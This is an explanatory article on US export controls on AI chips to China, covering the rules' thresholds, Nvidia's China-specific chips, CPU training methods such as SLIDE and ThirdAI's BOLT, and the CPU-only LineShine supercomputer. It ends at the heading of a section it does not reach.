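# Can China train frontier AI without restricted chips? CPU training, algorithmic efficiency, open-source release and US export controls

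## What do the chip controls restrict, and what would count as getting round them?

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to train artificial intelligence, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes the rules, justified them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by saying that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. Nvidia, an American firm whose processors dominate AI training, has the most at stake. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes these processors, but production abroad does not exempt them, because the rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

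Chinese developers have released strong models despite the controls, and people give conflicting explanations. Some argue that more efficient algorithms have made the restricted chips unnecessary, that ordinary processors can do the work, or that open publication of models spreads the benefits to everyone. Others point to Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Judging these explanations takes a little arithmetic and a fair amount of regulatory detail.

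### Why training uses GPUs, and how much calculation it takes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Nearly all the work is multiplying blocks of numbers and adding the results. A CPU, the general-purpose processor found in every computer, has a modest number of flexible cores, while a GPU has thousands of simpler ones that perform the same operation at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) write in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that GPUs became the standard for AI because their design suits this arithmetic.

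Nvidia widened the difference in 2017 by adding matrix engines, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers directly. The first version took two four-by-four blocks and did 64 multiply-and-add steps in one tick of the chip's clock. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the speed of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs on 16-bit numbers (a compact format common in AI) has doubled about every 1.4 years, while the speed of their memory has doubled only about every 3.3 years. A fast chip can therefore sit idle until data arrives, which is why AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory placed right beside the processor.

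Compute is the total amount of calculation, counted in FLOP: single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Researchers estimate the compute of a training run with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the rule is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When a model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. The rule gives a good estimate, but it leaves out some smaller computations.

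Take DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

(Anyone who puts all 671 billion parameters into the formula gets an answer 18 times too large.)

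A single chip doing 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the speed at which the US controls begin, would need almost 350 years to do that much computation at full speed. Real training runs reach only a share of peak speed, called their utilisation. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, ten thousand of these chips would finish in about a month.

A limit on the speed of each chip does not cap a buyer's total compute. A rich enough buyer can use more of the slower chips and pay for the extra electricity, buildings and cabling. The cabling is important because thousands of chips working on one model must constantly exchange results. BIS considered this need when it wrote the first rule.

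### How the rules define a controlled chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The legal text of February 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines it like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step counts as two operations, so in practice the score is the speed on the data sheet times the number of bits. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts.

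In October 2022 BIS set the threshold at 4,800, but controlled a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, scores 4,992 and has links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it only just met both thresholds.

But a chip had to meet both conditions to be restricted, so Nvidia could avoid the controls by staying under one limit. It made a version of the A100 with slower links, the A800, and then a similar version of the newer and much faster H100, the H800. The H800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. It also lost most of its speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need but AI training hardly uses. Its speed on 16-bit numbers did not change, so it was under the limit on link speed but more than three times over the limit on processing speed. Chinese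 buyers gave up communication speed, and engineers can hide part of that loss by exchanging data while the chips compute, as DeepSeek later did.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that link speed would no longer matter and that a TPP of 4,800 would be enough by itself to restrict a chip. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, an official told reporters that the aim was to stop "chiplet workarounds", in which a buyer combines many small chips to match a large one.

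An example shows how the density test does this. Imagine a designer who replaces one chip scoring 6,000 with three that score 2,000, each 300 square millimetres in area. All three are far below 4,800. Their density is 6.7, however, and the rules control any datacentre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier catches datacentre chips in either of two further ranges:

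- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

To avoid all the controls, a chip with a score of 2,000 would have to be larger than 625 square millimetres, which wastes expensive silicon.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, a little over 1% below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, which is 9% below the 3.2 threshold. This time Nvidia cut arithmetic speed, to 15% of the H100's at 16 bits. It kept the fast links, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

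| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Open until autumn 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Open until April 2025; allowed again from July 2025 |
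| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

Based on the speeds on Nvidia's data sheets, a developer would need between six and seven H20s to replace each H800 in a run like DeepSeek-V3's, at equal utilisation. For inference, which means running a finished model, however, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100. That is also roughly the ratio of the two chips' memory speeds, which makes sense because a model that writes one token at a time has to fetch its parameters from memory repeatedly, and this limits its speed. Inference has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model produces many attempted answers and learns from the ones that succeed. TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, and IFP argued in 2025 that BIS should add it to its tests.

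Del Sozzo and colleagues compare Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, with the best one it could export. The B300 has 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200, which became exportable later. Per dollar, the gaps are much smaller, at 5.16 and 2.57 times. These price-adjusted figures better reflect the controls' effect on a company with plenty of money and no limit on how many chips it may buy. Peak TPP still overstates the H20's disadvantage when memory is the bottleneck. (The paper dates the density test to a January 2025 rule, but BIS introduced it in October 2023.)

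### Controls on making chips

BIS also restricted what China needs to make advanced chips, because a ban on buying them would achieve little if China could manufacture equivalents. The October 2022 rule covered equipment for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce them. In October 2023, BIS added more types of equipment and extended the licence requirement to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes.

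The US extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. This control applies to HBM sold as a separate component, so a foreign chipmaker such as Huawei cannot freely buy it. It does not apply to an H20 chip with HBM already in the package. IFP reports that the plan leaked almost six months early and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. A January 2025 rule requires contract chip factories to presume that any advanced chip they make for a customer is a controlled datacentre chip unless they can show otherwise, for example through a data sheet from an approved designer.

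### From a near-total ban to licensed sales

The controls on finished chips have changed direction several times. Under the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed most licence applications with a presumption of denial, which in practice means refusal. The H800 was then on open sale for nearly seven months, by IFP's count, before the October 2023 revision stopped it. That revision, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they take delivery, so that they could not buy through foreign subsidiaries. For lower-tier chips, it created a lighter procedure in which the exporter notifies BIS and waits 25 days for an objection.

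In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule tightened the chip controls again, required licences for top chips worldwide, and added a control on the trained parameters of the most advanced unpublished models. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

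Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, on top of roughly a million already in the country. IFP argued that these orders probably broke a separate rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers, and in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it could not ship the chips without a licence. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration reversed the decision in July and then announced that it would take 15% of the revenue.

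A bigger concession came in December 2025, when President Trump cleared the sale of the H200, which matches the H100's computing performance and has faster memory. The rule that put this into effect appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. It has BIS review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions include a test of each shipment by an independent American laboratory, screening of remote users, and a cap on sales of each product to China at half of its sales in the United States.

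Six months later, on 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that there had been "very few" shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he also called the quantity trivial. About ten Chinese firms had permission to buy the chips by then. At the same hearing, Kessler said he saw no point in replacing the Diffusion Rule, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

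People still cite that testimony, although it was soon out of date. In August the Chinese government let in a first batch of H200s but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, and that its interim chief executive gave no reason. It adds that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H200s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about ten days. A run thirty times larger would take most of a year.

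Another 600,000 or so H200s were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Beijing was therefore partly responsible for any shortage of H200s among Chinese developers in late 2026. This makes it harder to judge the effect of the American controls from the number of American chips in China.

### Three meanings of "circumvent"

Talk of China "getting round" the chip controls runs together three quite different claims.

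One claim is that Chinese developers need less compute. A better algorithm might reach the same performance with a tenth of the FLOP, and using it breaks no rule. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency test this claim, as does DeepSeek's account of how it trained its models. Open-source release also reduces the compute needed, to the extent that a published model saves others from training their own. DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example, but DeepSeek trained it on H800s, American chips with the full arithmetic speed of the H100. The model is therefore evidence that a skilled team can use less compute, but not that it can do without Nvidia. DeepSeek's chief executive, whom IFP quotes, has said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

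Another claim is that developers can *use processors the rules do not cover*. Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading candidate, CPUs are the surprising one, and the H800 was also outside the rules until autumn 2023. The claim depends on whether these processors can deliver about 10^24 FLOP or more at an affordable cost. The evidence on CPUs comes from experiments with CPU-friendly algorithms and the record of supercomputers without GPUs, while the evidence on Ascend chips comes from real training runs and factory output.

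The chip controls can also cover CPUs. The TPP threshold depends on a chip's speed, whatever the manufacturer calls it. The 2022 rule also has a lower category that starts at 8 trillion operations per second and explicitly includes CPUs. Exporters can normally send chips in that category to China without a licence, but not if they know the chips will end up in a supercomputer. IFP invoked the same provision against the H20. A cluster of American CPUs large enough to train a big model might well count as a supercomputer. The CPU route is legally safest with Chinese-made processors or machines that China already has.

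The remaining claim is that developers obtain controlled chips anyway. Smuggling and purchases through shell companies are plainly illegal, but the legal status of renting is less clear. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the export controls did not prevent ordinary users in China from working on GPUs in foreign datacentres. In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies could require a licence, but only where there was knowledge that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That left most commercial training unaffected, at least until the US government issued new rules on remote access in November 2026. Prosecutions, cloud contracts and estimates of how many chips are in each location are all relevant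 to this claim. Buying H200s under licence is not circumvention, though it also adds to Chinese compute.

The same Chinese model can support opposite conclusions about the chip controls, depending on how its developer trained it. If the developer needed only a fraction of the usual compute, restricting chips achieves less than the United States hoped. If the developer used smuggled or rented Nvidia hardware, the chips mattered a great deal, and the problem is enforcement or gaps in the rules. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what hardware the developer used and for how long, which a benchmark score doesn't show.

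## Can a better algorithm let ordinary CPUs train models faster than GPUs?

If CPUs could train large models at a reasonable speed, the chip controls would miss most of the world's computing hardware. CPUs are in every office and university, and they have a large second-hand market. The best-known evidence that they might be fast enough comes from Rice University, where *SLIDE* (Chen, Medini and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network 3.5 times faster on CPUs than on an Nvidia V100, the leading GPU of the time.

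The result is valid within its limits, but it depends on a network with a very unusual shape that language models don't share.

### How SLIDE skips most of the arithmetic

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron has one weight for each of its inputs, and these weights are the model's parameters. To calculate how strongly a neuron responds, the computer multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. The total is large when the inputs and the weights follow a similar pattern. In a layer with very many neurons, only a few respond strongly to any one training example, but ordinary training computes all of them.

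SLIDE (short for Sub-LInear Deep learning Engine) looks for the strong responders without computing the rest. It relies on locality-sensitive hashing. A hash function turns a piece of data into a short code, and the code decides which "bucket" the data goes into. With a locality-sensitive hash function, similar items are more likely to land in the same bucket than dissimilar ones. Formally, a family of hash functions h has this property if there are a similarity level S, a factor c below 1, and two probabilities p1 > p2 such that:

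- if similarity(x, y) ≥ S, then Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≥ p1
- if similarity(x, y) < cS, then Pr[h(x) = h(y)] < p2

The simplest example is Simhash. It treats a list of numbers as an arrow in space, picks a random direction, and records one bit to show whether the arrow points broadly towards that direction or away from it. Two arrows separated by an angle θ get the same bit with probability p = 1 − θ/180°.

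One bit separates good neurons from bad ones poorly, so SLIDE joins K bits into a longer code. With K = 9, a neuron at 30 degrees to the input shares its bucket about 19% of the time. For a neuron at right angles to the input, the chance is 1 in 512. SLIDE also keeps L separate tables, each with its own random directions, so that a good neuron missing from one bucket can turn up in another. The chance of finding a neuron in at least one table is:

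1 − (1 − p^K)^L

With 50 tables, the neuron at 30 degrees is almost certain to appear in at least one, but about 9% of the neurons at right angles will appear too. SLIDE therefore benefits from not searching every table. It searches them in random order and stops when it has enough neurons.

Training then goes like this:

1. Before training, hash the weights of every neuron in the layer and file the neuron's number in the matching bucket of each table.
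2. For each training example, hash the layer's input with the same functions.
3. Look up the matching buckets. The neurons listed there are the active ones.
4. Compute the responses of the active neurons and treat all others as zero.
5. Compare the output with the right answer, and correct only the weights that belong to active neurons.
6. From time to time, hash the neurons again, because their weights have changed.

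Chen and colleagues did the first rehash after 50 rounds of training and then waited longer and longer between rehashes, because weights change fastest at the start.

The computer processes all the examples in a batch at once, each on its own thread (a separate stream of instructions). The threads update the shared weights without waiting for one another, which does no harm as long as two examples rarely change the same weights. These scattered lookups suit a CPU's flexible cores much better than a GPU's, which work best on numbers stored next to each other.

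### The saving on Amazon-670K

The main test was Amazon-670K, a public data set in which a network sees a product and has to predict related products. The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and an output layer with one neuron for each of 670,091 products. The output layer therefore has

670,091 × 128 ≈ 85.8 million weights,

and ordinary training uses every one of them for every example. SLIDE picked about 3,000 output neurons per example, or just under 0.5%, which leaves

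3,000 × 128 = 384,000 weights.

That is about 220 times less arithmetic in the output layer, which accounts for more than 99% of the computation, according to Chen and colleagues. The hidden layer needs fewer than 10,000 multiplications because a typical product has only about 75 of the 135,909 possible input features.

They also point out that if a fraction s of the neurons in every layer is active, only a fraction s² of the weights needs correcting. They didn't get this larger saving in their experiments, because they used hash tables only for the output layer.

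The measured speedup was far below 220. The test machine had two 22-core Intel Xeon processors and one V100 GPU. SLIDE on the 44 CPU cores was 2.7 times faster than TensorFlow, Google's widely used neural network library, on the V100. After the team tuned SLIDE's memory use, it was about 3.5 times faster. SLIDE needed the same number of training steps to reach the same accuracy, so its advantage came from faster steps. The paper gives training times of 2 hours for SLIDE and 5.5 for TensorFlow in one place, and 1 hour and 3.5 hours in another. Tuning SLIDE shouldn't have changed the GPU's time, so the ratios are safer to rely on than the hours. On a smaller task with about 205,000 outputs, SLIDE was only 1.8 times faster.

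The hashing did choose useful neurons. When Chen and colleagues had TensorFlow pick output neurons at random instead, the model needed about 20% of them to reach decent accuracy.

Two years later the Rice group and Intel described a faster version in *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (Daghaghi, Meisburger et al., 2021). It stores the weights of neighbouring neurons side by side in memory, uses instructions that process 16 or 32 numbers at a time, and does some calculations with 16-bit numbers. They tested it on two servers, one with 48 cores and one with 112. The "up to 7x" in the abstract is the speedup over the original SLIDE on the same CPU, though people sometimes repeat it as a lead over GPUs. The table gives speeds relative to TensorFlow on a V100 GPU, so anything above 1 is faster than the GPU.

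| Task | Output neurons | TensorFlow, 112 cores | Original SLIDE, 48 cores | New SLIDE, 48 cores | New SLIDE, 112 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-670K (products) | 670,091 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| WikiLSHTC-325K (Wikipedia categories) | 325,056 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Text8 (neighbouring words) | 253,855 | 0.89 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 15.5 |

### The GPU in these tests was barely working

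The first column of speeds in the table is odd because a CPU server almost matched the V100 when both ran the ordinary algorithm in TensorFlow, without hashing. In the 2019 tests, SLIDE needed only eight CPU cores to overtake the GPU on Amazon-670K. Either the task or the software was a very poor fit for the GPU.

A rough calculation supports this. At six operations per parameter for each example, one pass through the 490,449 training examples takes about 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP in the output layer. The V100 can do roughly 14 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so at peak speed a pass would take 18 seconds, and 3.5 hours would allow 700 passes. Daghaghi and colleagues reached good accuracy on the same data in "a few epochs" (passes). Unless the 2019 run needed vastly more passes, the V100 spent most of its time on something other than arithmetic, such as moving data or preparing inputs.

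The V100 also ran without its matrix engines, which accept only 16-bit numbers and make its peak speed about eight times higher. Daghaghi and colleagues tried TensorFlow's automatic switch to 16 bits, but it converted less than 10% of the operations and made training slightly slower, so they reported the 32-bit results.

Chen, Medini and colleagues say they took the GPU results "out-of-box" and did not investigate whether SLIDE's algorithm could run well on a GPU. Their comparison with the GPU therefore changed both the algorithm and the hardware. Comparing the two methods on a CPU isolates the effect of the algorithm. Their conference slides (2020) report 16 hours for TensorFlow and 1 hour for SLIDE. That is an impressive gain, but it doesn't show that a CPU beats a GPU when each runs the method that suits it best.

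The two Xeons in the comparison were also top-of-the-range server processors rather than ordinary CPUs, and they cost at least as much as the GPU. The V100 was Nvidia's best GPU in early 2019, so the complaint that it was old is only partly fair. But the A100 had replaced it by the time of the 2021 paper, and the H100 has almost eight times the V100's 16-bit speed.

### Large batches bring back the memory problem

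SLIDE's saving applies to each example separately, whereas training works on batches. Suppose that every example activates a random 0.5% of the neurons. A given neuron then has a 99.5% chance of being idle for one example, but its chance of being idle for a whole batch of 1,024 is tiny. The share of neurons that at least one example activates is

1 − 0.995^1024 ≈ 99.4%.

So the computer does less arithmetic but must still fetch nearly all the weights from memory for every batch. It uses each neuron's weights for only about five examples, whereas ordinary training would use them for all 1,024. Fetching weights becomes the slow part, and GPUs are better at that too. The V100's memory delivers 900 gigabytes per second, around six times as much as the memory of the two Xeons in the 2019 test.

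The true share must be lower than 99.4%, because real activations aren't random. Bestselling products and common words recur, and similar examples tend to activate the same neurons. Neither paper reports how much lower the share is, but Daghaghi and colleagues write that two threads usually select almost entirely different neurons, which suggests that the overlap is small. If the sets didn't overlap, 224 examples with 3,000 neurons each would cover the whole layer. Heavy overlap would cause a different problem, because SLIDE's threads write to the shared weights without waiting for one another, which works only while collisions are rare.

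The results fit this argument, though they don't prove it. Chen and colleagues used a batch of 256 on Amazon-670K, where the same formula gives 72%. Daghaghi and colleagues raised the batch to 1,024 because smaller ones got stuck at around 32% precision, compared with more than 35% for the larger one. At that setting the original SLIDE on 48 cores was slower than the V100. (The processors and the version of TensorFlow had changed as well.)

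The new version regained the lead mostly through its better memory layout. Storing neurons side by side helps because a batch needs so many of them. It also helps that this output layer takes up only about 340 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, which the two older Xeons could read in a few milliseconds.

### Language models have the wrong shape

Rice University's *Deep learning rethink overcomes major obstacle in AI industry* quotes Anshumali Shrivastava, who led the work, as claiming that CPUs outperformed GPUs on "industry-scale recommendation datasets with large fully connected architectures". Later accounts often omitted that qualification.

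A language model also ends in a wide output layer, with one neuron for each possible token, but that layer accounts for little of the computation. In DeepSeek-V3 it has about 129,000 neurons with 7,168 weights each, or 0.93 billion weights in total. That is 2.5% of the 37 billion parameters active for each token. If SLIDE eliminated all of the output layer's computation, training would need 2.5% less compute, whereas on Amazon-670K it removed almost all of the compute.

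To save more computation, SLIDE would have to work on the model's inner layers. It is much less suited to these because they are narrower, so hashing offsets more of the saving. For Amazon-670K, SLIDE computed 400 hash values per input (eight for each of 50 tables) to avoid computing 667,000 neurons. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, if a hash value took as much computation as a neuron, those 400 values would limit the saving to a factor of 25. Real hash values take less computation than that, but Daghaghi and colleagues found them to be an important bottleneck even in very wide layers.

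The inner layers are also harder to thin out than an output layer, where only a handful of answers are plausible. Many inner neurons each contribute a little, and an error in one layer feeds into dozens of later ones. Mixture-of-experts language models successfully compute only part of the network, but they switch whole blocks on and off, which leaves large, regular multiplications that GPUs do well.

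SLIDE has its biggest lead on Text8, which is language data, but the network has the same shape as the Amazon one. The model is word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns about words by predicting their neighbours. It has a single hidden layer of 200 neurons between an input and an output that each have 253,855 entries.

Even recommendation systems have not moved entirely to CPUs. Persia, a system for training recommendation models of up to 100 trillion parameters, keeps the huge lookup tables on CPUs and does the dense calculations on GPUs. Companies such as Cerebras design chips specifically for sparse calculation, and those chips don't resemble CPUs.

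### What became of ThirdAI

Shrivastava and Tharun Medini, another of SLIDE's inventors, founded a company called ThirdAI in 2021 to sell the idea. InnovationMap, a Houston business site, reported a $6 million seed round that September. Cervin Ventures (2021), an investor, published the company's claim that its software, BOLT, trained networks with 1% or less of the usual FLOP, and added that even older CPUs could train billion-parameter models faster than A100 GPUs. In August 2023, Lakshman, Pranav and colleagues (2023), engineers at the company, described how to spread such training over many CPU machines.

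The following month, ThirdAI (2023) announced BOLT2.5B, which it called the first generative language model trained only on CPUs. ThirdAI trained the 2.5-billion-parameter model on about 40 billion tokens in 20 days, using ten Intel Sapphire Rapids processors. The company said the model rivalled GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, in preliminary tests.

This is the best evidence that a sparse method can train a language model on CPUs at all, and the company gave enough figures to check it. An ordinary model of that size would need

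6 × (2.5 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^9) = 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

One H100 at 40% utilisation would finish that in about 17 or 18 days, so ten new server CPUs with ThirdAI's method did roughly the work of one H100 without it. This comparison is generous to ThirdAI, because it assumes a sparse model is as good as an ordinary one with the same number of parameters. Sapphire Rapids processors also have their own matrix engines, so it isn't clear how much of the speed came from sparsity.

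ThirdAI preferred to compare its run with the training of GPT-2 XL, which it said took 128 V100s ten days on 170 billion tokens. By those figures, each V100 ran at about 11% of its 16-bit peak, so the GPU side of this comparison was slow too.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 5,500 times as much compute as BOLT2.5B would have needed if it had been an ordinary model. At ThirdAI's rate, a run of that size would occupy around 18,000 CPUs for two months, assuming no losses from linking the machines together. A government could buy that many processors. The larger doubt is whether the method would still produce a good model at that scale, since the only public test produced one that was only as good as models from 2019.

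ThirdAI did not go on to train bigger models. It later made search, chatbot and text classification products for companies that wanted to use their existing servers. According to Stackforce's career profile *Tharun Kumar Reddy Medini*, ServiceNow, a software company, acquired ThirdAI, and Medini moved there in August 2025 to lead work on enterprise search.

### Models that avoid multiplication

Some newer methods try to remove the heavy multiplication, and headlines about them often suggest that GPUs are no longer necessary. For export controls, it matters whether a method saves work in training or only in inference.

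Microsoft's BitNet restricts each weight to −1, 0 or +1. (People call such models "1-bit", though a weight with three possible values takes about 1.58 bits.) Multiplying by a weight then only requires adding, subtracting or skipping the input, and the weights take up much less memory. That suits CPUs, and *1-bit AI Infra* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents software that runs trained BitNet models on them without changing the output.

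Three-valued weights do not reduce the computation needed for training. Each correction is far too small to push a weight from 0 to 1, so the computer must keep a high-precision copy of every weight. It rounds the copy to −1, 0 or +1 to make a prediction, then applies the correction to the unrounded version. Microsoft used GPUs to train a 2-billion-parameter BitNet model this way on 4 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that is 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, 80 times the figure for BOLT2.5B.

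In 2024, a team led from the University of California, Santa Cruz, introduced "MatMul-free" language models, which avoid matrix multiplication. These models use three-valued weights and also replace attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another and normally requires large matrix multiplications. The team trained the largest model, which had 2.7 billion parameters, on Nvidia H100s. The team's software reduced the memory needed for training, but the main savings came in inference, especially on custom hardware.

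SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the one most relevant to China. Its neurons send brief pulses, loosely as brain cells do, and otherwise stay silent. In 2025 the researchers released details of two models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, which they trained on GPUs from MetaX, a Chinese chip company. They started from an existing open model made by Alibaba, so most of the learning had already taken place on other hardware. The largest speed gains are in reading very long inputs, and the energy savings from silent neurons depend on special chips. SpikingBrain is therefore evidence about Chinese GPUs and tells us little about CPUs.

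Recent work on modest hardware is much smaller in scale. In March 2026, Tether's *LoRA Fine-Tuning BitNet b1.58 LLMs on Heterogeneous Edge GPUs via QVAC Fabric* announced software for adapting BitNet models on laptops and phones. The software uses LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so it needs a model that has already been pretrained.

A hobby project called FlashLM trained a language model from scratch on a CPU in 40 hours. LocalGuy's *CPU-Trained Language Model Outperforms GPU Baseline After 40 Hours* reports a perplexity of 1.36, meaning that on average the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.36 equally likely tokens. A score that low probably means the text was very simple. FlashLM has 29.7 million parameters, and even BOLT2.5B was 84 times larger.

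## Can a supercomputer built only from CPUs train a large AI model?

LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China, has 45,360 CPUs and no GPUs, compared with the ten processors ThirdAI used to train its language model. In June 2026 it ranked first on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, with 2.198 exaFLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second). That is about 80% of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It was still first in November, when TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, gets more than 99% of its performance from GPUs, according to slides on Argonne National Laboratory's website (2026).

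At least two research teams have used LineShine to train AI models at more than 10^18 FLOP/s. At the higher of their two speeds, it would need about 25 days to match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. But nobody has shown that LineShine can train a large language model at that speed. Its chips also have little in common with the CPUs in office computers.

LineShine's first place on the TOP500 is also weak evidence of how well it can train AI. The ranking depends on how fast a machine solves a huge set of equations with 64-bit numbers, whereas AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. On HPL-MxP, a companion test that allows shorter numbers for most of the work, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaFLOP/s, while El Capitan has scored 16.7. In a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune (2026), experts said the ranking did not make LineShine the world's fastest AI computer.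 The list also omits machines whose owners don't submit results, including most of the big AI companies' clusters.

### A CPU with the parts of an AI chip

Most of the public information about LineShine's processor, the LX2, comes from *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). Jack Dongarra is an American computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500. The LX2 has 304 cores that use the instruction set of Arm, the British company whose designs are in most phones. It has 32 gigabytes of HBM in the same package as the cores and 256 gigabytes of slower memory outside it.

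Each core also contains a matrix engine. The engine takes a column of numbers and a row of numbers, multiplies every number in the column by every number in the row, and adds the products to a grid of running totals. With eight 64-bit numbers on each side, it loads 16 numbers and performs 64 multiply-and-add steps, or 128 operations, in one tick of the clock. For the whole chip, that gives

304 cores × (1.55 × 10^9 ticks per second) × 128 ≈ 60.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

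At 16 bits the chip is four times as fast, performing about 241 trillion operations per second. The matrix engines supply most of this speed. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) reports that their peak speed is roughly four times that of the cores' standard instructions for processing several numbers at once.

The table compares the LX2 with Nvidia's H100 and GB300, a version of the B300. The power and memory figures for Nvidia's chips come mostly from *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), and the calculation speeds from Nvidia's data sheets.

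| | LX2 | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 64 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | 60 | 67 | about 1.3 |
| Speed at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | 241 | 989 | about 2,500 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 32 | 80 | 288 |
| HBM speed (TB/s) | 4 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Power (watts) | 690 | 700 | 1,400 |
| 16-bit speed per watt (trillion FLOP/s) | 0.35 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

At 64 bits the LX2 is nearly as fast as an H100, which explains how LineShine came first in the TOP500. At 16 bits it is only a quarter as fast and uses almost the same power, though this comparison is slightly unfair to the LX2 because an H100 also needs a separate CPU to run its server. Nvidia removed almost all 64-bit arithmetic from the GB300 to make room for more of the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so a machine built from GB300s could do badly on the TOP500's test and still train models far faster than LineShine.

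The LX2 is a CPU in the sense that it runs the operating system and ordinary programs by itself. It is fast at AI because it has matrix engines and HBM, the two features that set AI chips apart. SLIDE's inventors wanted to use processors that people already owned, whereas LineShine's designers built a new one, so we can infer almost nothing from the LX2's performance about what a warehouse of ordinary servers could do.

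### The satellite-image model

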